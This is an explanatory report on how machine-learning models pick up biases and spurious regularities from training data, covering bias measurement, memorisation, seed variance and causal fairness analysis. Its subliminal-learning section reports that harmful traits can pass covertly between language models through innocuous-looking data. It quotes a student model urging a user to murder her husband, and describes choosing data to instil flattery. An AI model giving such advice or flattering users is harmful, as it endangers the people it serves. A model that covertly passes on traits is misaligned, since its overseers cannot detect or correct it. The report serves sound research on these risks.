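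The researchers selected sentence pairs on which the model made this kind of mistake, then edited the documents that mentioned the professions involved. For mostly male jobs they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and in a separate experiment they did the reverse for mostly female jobs. A pronoun qualified if it appeared in the same document as the profession, even if it did not refer to the worker. The edits changed 4 to 12 per cent of the documents but less than 1 per cent of the tokens.

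Gender bias, measured as accuracy on stereotyped sentences minus accuracy on their counterparts, fell in both models and for both groups of jobs, with a larger drop in the smaller model. The larger model's results come from only 29 and 18 sentence pairs, so they are better evidence that its bias fell than of how much it fell.

Together, the two experiments show that models learn knowledge and stereotypes from similar statistics. Seeing words together in the same document helped the models learn which city is a country's capital and which gender to expect in a job. A training method that weakened every such association would therefore make the model lose knowledge too.

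Pronoun swapping is also better as a test than as a remedy. It turns a true biography of a male engineer into a false one that describes him as a woman. This doesn't matter when the aim is to find out how pronouns affect the model, but a developer who wanted the model to know about real engineers would have to leave such biographies unchanged.

### Planting a known regularity

When editing natural training text removes only part of a behaviour, the rest may come from documents the search missed or from something else. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by adding a pattern to the data themselves, so that they know in advance what a model should and should not rely on. Some have trained language models on invented biographies, for example, or inserted made-up facts partway through training.

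The best-known planted regularity is in the image set Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the water backgrounds as oceans and lakes and the land backgrounds as forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of each type of bird appeared on the matching background.

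| Training pictures | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background is spurious in Eisenstein's sense, because changing it never changes the kind of bird. A standard classifier was right 97.3 per cent of the time on new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0 per cent of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

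Sagawa and colleagues then used a method that concentrates training on whichever of the four groups has the highest loss. They combined it with a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the model from fitting the training pictures perfectly, and this raised the worst group's accuracy to 84.6 per cent. But the method requires every training picture to be labelled with its group, so it works only for regularities that somebody has already identified.

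A model can recognise birds and still score badly on mismatched pictures because it gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on a version of the data with no mismatched pictures. It got only 38.4 per cent right in its worst group, but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set with balanced backgrounds, corrected much of the problem. These models had already been trained on ImageNet, which may explain some of their ability to recognise birds.

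Results from Waterbirds do not always carry over to other data. Waterbirds passed all three validity tests that Bell and colleagues applied to spurious-correlation benchmarks, including whether it ranks methods in the same order as similar benchmarks do. But the method that did best on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image set, whose difficulty does not seem to come mainly from a spurious correlation.

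The association between waterbirds and water partly reflects the real world. *SpurLens* (2025) found that models with no special training on Waterbirds also did worse when the background did not match the bird. They may have learned the association from ordinary photographs, though the unnatural look of the pasted pictures could also have lowered their accuracy.

Planted regularities can also show what happens when a model relies on several at once. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each cue's weight is added to a total when the cue agrees with the label and subtracted when it misleads. The model is right if the total is positive. In an invented example, the bird has a weight of 1, and the background and a watermark each have a weight of 2. If the background misleads but the watermark helps, the total is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and the model is right. If a developer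 then edits the training data so that the watermark predicts nothing, and retrains the model, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the model gets the same picture wrong. In the worst case, where the background and watermark both mislead, the same edit raises the total from −3 to −1.

Alavi proves that, in this simplified setting, removing a cue never lowers accuracy in the worst group but can lower it in others. Tests on image networks showed signs of both effects. So if a developer edits one stereotype out of the data and then sees more errors from another, the model may have learned the second stereotype before the edit, with the first hiding its effects.

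### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Editing experiments require someone to guess which documents to change, but the cause may lie in data that nobody would suspect. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest examples in 2025 and published them in *Nature* the following year. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes how the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had this "teacher" produce data made up only of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

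Both students learned only from numbers, so the difference must have come from which teacher produced the numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It also happened when students learned from computer code, and when the teacher had harmful tendencies, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. One student told a user who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article.

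In these experiments, a trait passed mainly between copies of the same model. One explanation is that a preference slightly changes the teacher's internal state, which changes the numbers it chooses. A student with the same internal structure can imitate those choices most easily by moving towards the same state. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few places where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect.

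Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained the students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments to them. The effect was strongest with adjustments of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights instead.

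The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one setting, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. When tested without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

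Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this account in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in a small Pythia model even when they trained all its weights. They also found it between different models, though it was usually much weaker there. For each pairing, this table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students.

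| Teacher and student, trained on numbers | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is therefore stronger when the models share a starting point, but it can occur without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often needed long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

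To find out what carried the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Counting how often each number appears could therefore reveal part of the signal, but only to an auditor who had numbers from a neutral teacher for comparison. Even then, the counts would show that the numbers were unusual, but not that they were related to animals, and a search for "owl" would find nothing.

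Testing the student only for the expected trait can also miss the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a related preference, such as one for a similar colour, sometimes more strongly than they pick up the teacher's own. The data need not come from the teacher either. In some of the settings *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested, a student picked up a trait only from the scores another model gave the student's answers.

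Most of these experiments used simple traits such as favourite animals, and it is not known whether a stereotype about a group would pass as easily. The most relevant evidence for ordinary datasets comes from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which used a way of choosing examples without writing or editing any. The researchers started with about 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair they calculated

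w = [log p(preferred | instruction) − log p(rejected | instruction)] − [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)],

where p is the probability that a model gives to an answer. The first bracket uses the model with a hidden instruction, such as one to behave harmfully, and the second uses it without. A high w means that the instruction makes the model favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would.

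Compared with training on a random selection, training on 25,000 pairs chosen this way increased flattery or harmful behaviour, depending on the instruction. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that chose the pairs. A developer who uses one model to filter another's training data could in principle pass on a trait this way without noticing.

Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend checking where training data came from and which models helped to make it, Live Science reports. An auditor with access to the data may also be able to identify the hidden trait. The researchers who chose the 25,000 pairs used a program to search for a written instruction that would account for them, and it found instructions that matched the trait.

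## Separating stable patterns from chance

Two models trained on different data will usually behave differently, but so will two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. So a researcher has to check that chance did not produce a pattern before explaining it. Chance can enter through the choice of examples, mistakes in the labels and the training run.

At the invented hiring firm, applicants with file numbers ending in 7 succeeded by chance in the original sample, and data on the next 1,000 applicants would show this. Suppose a clerk had also mistyped some of the hiring decisions. A second clerk who re-entered them from the paper files would make different errors, so any pattern that depended on the first clerk's errors would disappear. To measure the effect of chance in the training run, the developer can train again on the same files with a different random seed.

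Training a model on a new sample normally also means using a new random seed, so the new model can differ from the old one because of either change. Retraining on the old data with a different seed shows how much of the difference the seed alone could explain.

### Mistakes in the labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful given a model's predictions. Five paid workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they judged a random sample of the flagged examples. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

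On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1 per cent for a set of quick sketches. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the program had not flagged.

In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed the test, but only about half of these had a clear replacement. For 597 pictures, most workers thought both the original label and the program's suggestion applied, and for 293 most thought neither did. The workers reached no majority on another 598.

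Relabelling works well against random mistakes. If five people independently choose between two labels and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. Relabelling does not help with mistakes that people share, and Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the confirmed errors were systematic. For example, people are more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player".

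Models can learn systematic errors. On the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the test sets did not change which models ranked highest, but it would have if a modestly larger share of the pictures had been mislabelled.

Better labels sometimes require a better definition of the outcome. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. A return to prison does not always mean a new offence, because courts can take so long that someone is sentenced after release for a crime committed before the first prison term. The researchers turned the legal rules into a labelling program, and specialists checked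 random samples of its output until they found no more errors. The program labelled about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi had learned from.

### Memorising noise

A decade ago, many researchers thought neural networks did well on new data because something limited what they could learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) undermined that explanation. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with random ones, and a network with about 1.6 million weights still learned every training label. On new pictures it was right 9.8 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing, whereas the same network trained on the true labels was right about 86 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels.

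A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the patterns a model used are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) re-examines the experiment and describes the remaining puzzle as how a learning method can generalise well without being restricted to simple models.

Memorisation can also be useful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a training example as

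P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on the example, if trained without it),

where the probabilities cover the random choices in training. If networks classify a picture correctly 95 per cent of the time when they have trained on it and 15 per cent when they have not, its memorisation score is 0.8.

Suppose a collection contains one photograph of an unusual bird. Learning its label will help with later photographs if that kind of bird turns up again, and will gain nothing if it doesn't. One example is not enough to tell which is true, so the best policy is to learn the label of every such example. This applies even if a label might be wrong, as long as it is still the most likely one. But if the collection has many similar birds, their labels show which answer is right, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

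Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples would be the only one of their kind. A method that failed to fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible method. The extra errors would be mainly on rare kinds, so a developer who limits memorisation to keep out noise or protect privacy may lower accuracy most for small groups of people.

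In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this argument by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet. For every picture, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32 per cent of pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6. That difference is small, but individual cases support the theory more directly. For 1,298 test pictures (2.6 per cent), accuracy depended noticeably on exactly one memorised training picture.

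Later work qualifies the benefit of memorisation. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used a different estimate of memorisation and found that removing the least memorised pictures hurt accuracy more than removing the most memorised ones. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows that memorisation makes spurious correlations more harmful. A network could classify most pictures in Waterbirds by their backgrounds and memorise the few exceptions. Its training loss would then be close to zero, so further training would do little to teach it what the birds look like. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine rare features it has memorised to handle new cases.

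A network can learn the true pattern even when memorised noise hides it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, and gave them wrong answers for up to 80 per cent of the training sums. The networks learned the wrong answers and did badly on new sums. But when the researchers broke each unit's weights into regular waves and kept only the strongest wave, accuracy on new sums became almost perfect, which showed that the networks had also learned the rule.

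Random errors are relatively easy to separate from a true rule because they follow no consistent pattern. If 80 per cent of the answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over 112 possibilities, any particular error, such as being one too high, accounts for about 0.7 per cent of the examples, while the true rule accounts for 20 per cent. But if managers all mark women down, their errors are consistent, and a network will learn the prejudice as a rule.

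Separating the rule from the noise inside a model is difficult. Liu and Lu had less success when they sorted whole units into those that carried the rule and those that carried noise. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models trained on some wrong answers used the same intermediate steps to recall those answers as to reason correctly, and that disrupting these steps damaged both the recall and the reasoning.

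Large language models also have limited room for noise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on ordinary text memorised it until they reached that limit, then relied more on reusable patterns. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained one such model on some 7 terabytes of text, about 2,000 times as much. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion weights, but it suggests that a model will seldom retain a single accidental pairing of words from a huge corpus. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has much more room to memorise accidents.

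### How bias develops during training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints from language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used two sets of matched sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs in ten categories) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs in four). In one pair from CrowS-Pairs, a sentence about old people being unable to learn new tricks has a counterpart about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length.

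Bias appeared early in the training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1 to 55.9 per cent in the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5 per cent of initial training, and the steep rise was over within 130,000 steps, or 6.8 per cent. General language ability improved over the same period, and its correlation with the CrowS-Pairs score was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on which checkpoints the researchers included. The correlation is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate.

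The comparison with the training text is more informative. The researchers measured how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v))],

where p(u, v) reflects how often the words u and v appear within 40 words of each other. The result is 0 if they meet as often as chance would predict and 2 if they meet four times as often. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the group and the non-stereotyped word from the PMI of the group and the stereotyped word. They then checked whether pairs with a larger difference also drew a stronger stereotyped preference from the model, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length.

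There was no such link at the start of training, but it was statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards on both tests, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. General improvement during training cannot explain the link, because the comparison is between sentences at the same point in training. The link is still a correlation, and the pronoun-swapping experiments are better evidence that co-occurrence causes stereotyped answers.

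Bias scores changed little in the later stages of training. To see whether post-training altered the internal source of the bias, the researchers added noise to the words that named a group, which weakened the model's preference. They then restored the original internal state at one position in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. A state copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own state, and the reverse was also true. The strength of individual preferences changed modestly, and for professions it rose by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

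Thaler and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues found large shifts towards women after post-training. Their findings probably differ from these results because the studies used different measures. A model can keep its ranking of which sentences are more likely and still write about more women when asked for a story.

### How much the seed matters

To measure the effect of the seed, Yahia and colleagues used ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The models come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to give researchers ten seeds for each of five model sizes. *PolyPythias* found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

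Bias developed similarly in all ten versions, and their final overall scores were close, with standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for physical appearance, however, differed by up to 19.44 points.

That category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. The lowest-scoring model chose the stereotyped sentence in 33 of them and the highest in 47. The range for a leftover category was even wider, at 27.27 points, but that category has only 11 pairs, so the range amounts to three pairs.

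A calculation shows how much variation to expect from so few pairs. Suppose each model decided every pair by tossing a weighted coin that lands on the stereotyped sentence with probability p, the average score. With n pairs, the standard deviation of the models' scores would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For physical appearance, p is 0.571 and n is 72, which gives 5.83 points. Ten such models would typically range over about 18 points, which is about as much as the real models varied.

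| Category in CrowS-Pairs | Pairs | Standard deviation across ten seeds | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 5.83 |
| Disability | 65 | 3.91 | 5.55 |
| Religion | 111 | 1.74 | 4.61 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 2.25 | 2.22 |

Scores for religion and gender varied much less than coin tosses would, which suggests that models with different seeds share firm preferences about many of those sentences. Scores for physical appearance provide no such evidence. These standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only ten seeds, but one run's physical-appearance score is clearly a poor guide to another's.

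Choosing the random seed with the best score on one bias test does not solve the problem either. The version closest to 50 per cent on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the rankings changed during training.

### Comparing data recipes

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 data recipes (different selections and mixtures of training text), using one model for each. On StereoSet, the model trained on 75 per cent DCLM-Baseline (a collection of filtered web text) and 25 per cent Dolma scored 63.49 per cent. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline alone scored 61.92 per cent.

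To judge this gap of about 1.6 points, suppose that each score has a standard deviation of 0.84 from the seed. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

√(0.84² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.2 points.

Chance alone would produce a gap of 1.6 points or more about one time in five, so the gap is weak evidence that the mixture made the model more biased. Comparing 25 recipes also gives 300 pairs, and dozens of them would show gaps that large even if the recipes made no difference. Training each model five times and comparing the averages would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.5, and a gap of 1.6 would then be fairly convincing.

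Some of the gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. Keeping only the 3 per cent of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier ranked highest for educational content lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15 to 52.00. By the same calculation, with a standard deviation of 1.21 across seeds, the drop is more than four standard deviations. The StereoSet score fell by about 2 points, which chance could more easily explain.

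These calculations use the variation between seeds in one set of models to estimate chance in another. The models trained with ten different seeds had 410 million parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while those trained with the 25 recipes had about 1 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens of other text. The seed might matter more or less for the larger models, and only repeating the same recipes with different seeds would show how much.

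Sharing a baseline can also mislead. The researchers report that the physical-appearance score rose for every version of Dolma from which they removed a source, such as Reddit or computer code. But they compared every version with the same single run on the full corpus. If that run happened to score low, every removal would seem to increase bias.

### When equally accurate models disagree about people

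Models that are about equally accurate overall can make different predictions for the same person, and average scores can hide these differences even when they are large. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it can arise from the random seed, modelling choices or the training sample. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on separate samples from the same population will agree on most cases. The work is motivated partly by the concern that disagreement makes decisions look arbitrary.

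In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of a medical task and a network design. The networks in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In all but one set, the researchers could not statistically distinguish any network's accuracy from the best network's. Yet the share of images on which at least one network disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood-cell images to 50 per cent for one set of breast ultrasounds. A patient's diagnosis from one of these images could therefore depend on the starting weights.

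The share of people who receive conflicting predictions depends on how many models a researcher trains, since an extra model can add disagreements but never remove them. The chance that two randomly chosen models agree does not shift in one direction as models are added. Singh and Castillo report both measures for 78 similarly accurate models that predict reoffending. Two models agreed about a person 91 per cent of the time, but about 30 per cent of the 1,881 people in the test received different predictions from different models. Among those people, a typical split would be 64 models against 14, so for most of them a large majority of models agreed, but the prediction still depended on which model the prison service happened to adopt.

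Agreement of 91 per cent also means that the models made many of the same mistakes. If two models each made independent mistakes on 35 per cent of people, they would agree only 54.5 per cent of the time.

One response is to give each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with single models from an earlier stage of the study, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. The current RisCanvi misses 84.3 per cent of reoffenders but wrongly flags only 5.2 per cent of non-reoffenders, so replacing it with this method would still wrongly flag more people. Lockfisch and colleagues instead recommend that a doctor review any image on which the networks do not agree enough.

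Human judgement may already offset some of the arbitrariness in model scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models, one trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two years. Each model sorted applicants into ten bands, and for 73.2 per cent of applicants the two bands differed. Admissions officers saw the full application and one of the two scores, chosen at random.

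Among applicants whose scores differed, the chance of admission was an estimated 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference too small to distinguish from zero (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1 points). But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so the data are also compatible with a higher score improving someone's chances by a quarter. The officers also used the score only as a hint. If a system rejected everyone below a fixed score, the choice of model would decide whether some applicants were rejected.

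### Stable patterns that are still wrong

If models trained with different random seeds agree on a pattern, it is not an accident of the seed, but it may still be false or unfair. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks in a set misclassified. A hospital that referred only the images on which the networks disagreed to doctors would miss these errors. At the invented hiring firm, models trained with any seed would learn the managers' discrimination against women, because it is in the records.

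A stable result can also be an artefact of the test. On CrowS-Pairs, OLMo 2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in 20.7 per cent of the pairs about religion and 56.9 per cent of those about gender before any training, when its weights were still random. The model had not yet learned anything about religion or gender, so these figures probably reflect the wording of the sentences, such as how the model divides the names of different groups into tokens. After 10,000 training steps, the religion score had risen to 35.1 per cent. Someone who took 50 per cent as the score of an unbiased model would conclude that the model leaned against religious stereotypes, although training had moved it towards them.

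## Causal analysis of group differences

A gap between men and women can appear in every sample and with every random seed and still have several possible causes. Causal analysis tries to divide the gap among those causes, so that people can judge each one separately.

### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes for autumn 1973 and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women. An associate dean feared a lawsuit, and officials asked the statistician Peter Bickel to examine the figures. Nobody sued, according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (refsmmat, 2016), although many textbooks say somebody did.

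Bickel and his colleagues found that women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants, such as English. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which together had a wider admissions gap than the whole university.

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
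|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7 per cent of the women did.

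### Drawing the causes as a graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) draw the Berkeley case with arrows from gender to department, from department to admission, and from gender straight to admission. The arrow from gender to admission represents direct discrimination. The route through department represents an indirect effect, and a variable along such a route is called a mediator. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out an effect, while a drawn arrow allows for one that might turn out to be zero.

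A gap can also come from a confounder. In an invented example, a tool for predicting reoffending flags 50 per cent of people under 25 and 20 per cent of older people, whatever their ethnic group. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are under 25, it flags 38 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second. Belonging to a group does not change anyone's age, so the six-point gap comes entirely from confounding. Plečko and Bareinboim call this part of a gap "spurious", in the statistical sense.

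The size of a gap between groups does not reveal its cause. At two hypothetical universities, 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments, and the rest apply to the arts. One university admits 80 per cent of science applicants and 10 per cent of arts applicants, whatever their gender. The other admits 24 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, whatever their department. Both admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women, but only the second discriminates directly. Admission records for each department would distinguish the two.

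### Dividing a gap into parts

Consider a simpler university, also invented. Department A admits 60 per cent of its applicants and department B admits 20 per cent. Of the men, 80 per cent apply to A and the rest to B. Of the women, 20 per cent apply to A and the rest to B. The overall admission rates are

men: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 per cent
women: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 per cent.

The gap is 24 points, although each department treats men and women alike. If both departments discriminated by admitting women at a rate five points lower than men, the women's overall rate would fall to 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 15 = 23 per cent, and the gap would grow to 29 points. The direct part of the gap is the part that would disappear if the departments treated women as they treat men and women still applied to the same departments. The women's rate would then rise from 23 to 28 per cent, so 5 points of the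 gap are direct and the other 24 are indirect.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the 24 points are fair. Women may prefer the subjects that B teaches. Teachers may have steered girls away from the mathematics that A requires, in which case the injustice happened before anyone applied. Or the university may give B few places because it values subjects that attract women less highly. All three explanations fit the figures, but they call for different remedies or none.

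The direct part must be five points here because the penalty is the same in both departments. At Berkeley, the difference between men's and women's admission rates varied by department, so the direct part depends on how the calculation weights each department. Freedman and colleagues weighted each of the six departments by its total number of applicants, which gives the middle row of this table. The other rows use the number of male applicants and the number of female applicants as weights.

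| Spread of applications | Admitted at men's rates | Admitted at women's rates |
|---|---|---|
| As the men applied | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| As all applicants did | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| As the women applied | 30.3% | 30.3% |

The direct effect favoured women by seven percentage points, four points or not at all, depending on the calculation. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from department A, which admitted women at a far higher rate than men but received only 108 applications from women. None of the three calculations finds direct discrimination against women overall, but an analyst who reports only one should tell readers about that choice.

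Plečko and Bareinboim prove that any gap is the sum of a direct, an indirect and a confounded part, provided that the indirect part starts where the direct part ends. To calculate the parts from records, the analyst must also sort the variables correctly into confounders, which group membership does not influence, and mediators, which it may. The calculation also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables. Their *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* divides the confounded part among separate confounders, such as age and sex. This works on ordinary records only if the analyst takes the confounders in order, with causes before their effects.

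Discrimination can occur even when the direct effect is zero. In another of their examples, a firm is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 percentage points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and old applicants, the two effects cancel out. The analyst has to look at each age group separately to find them.

### Deciding which routes are acceptable

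American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, which corresponds to the direct arrow. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another, and an employer can sometimes defend such a rule as a business necessity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this defence into a formal condition. Someone lists the routes that business necessity justifies, and the effect along every other route must be zero.

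This is a form of path-specific fairness, which Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) helped to develop. The invented university has to remove the five-point penalty, and it can keep the other 24 points of the gap only if it may take the choice of department into account. The method needs a graph detailed enough to separate the acceptable routes from the others. For example, a single arrow from gender to department combines the effect of women's interests with the effect of their teachers' discouragement.

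Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023) point out in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* that an institution can discriminate through an acceptable route if a rule doesn't limit how much influence may pass along it. American lenders did something similar when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods where mostly ethnic minorities lived. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply to the invented university, which drops its penalty on women but moves places from B to A, so that A now admits 65 per cent of its applicants and B 15 per cent. The university then admits 55 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women. This 30-point gap is wider than the gap with the penalty, though none of it is direct.

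### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply causal reasoning to individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be the person's group, X the other recorded facts, and U the background factors that nobody recorded. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

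P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_b(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group b. The subscript gives the group in the imagined world, while the facts after the bar describe the real person.

Suppose that unequal schooling lowers one group's test scores by exactly ten points, and that a member of that group scores 70. Inferring her background factors from that score and then changing her group in the equation gives a new score of 80. A predictor that uses the raw score fails the counterfactual test because it would treat her differently at 70 and 80, while one that uses the inferred background factors passes.

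As with the hiring records, leaving the group out of the data is not enough. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that group. If the insurer also records ethnicity, a linear model can correct for the group's preference and use only the part of the colour preference that reflects aggressive driving.

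Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. The weakest is to use only recorded facts that group membership does not influence, but there are often hardly any of these. The next is to assume that an unrecorded factor, such as knowledge, helps produce the recorded facts. The strongest is to write an exact equation for each fact and attribute whatever group membership does not explain to the individual.

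The researchers tried the two stronger levels on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The fair model that assumed a knowledge factor had an error of 0.929, and the fair model with exact equations had an error of 0.918. The researchers believe that race and sex bias the first-year grades too, so some of the accuracy the fair models lost may be accuracy at predicting biased grades. They assumed that their causal graph was correct when they tested the ordinary models for fairness, so those results illustrate the method but cannot confirm the graph.

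### Learning from records of past discrimination

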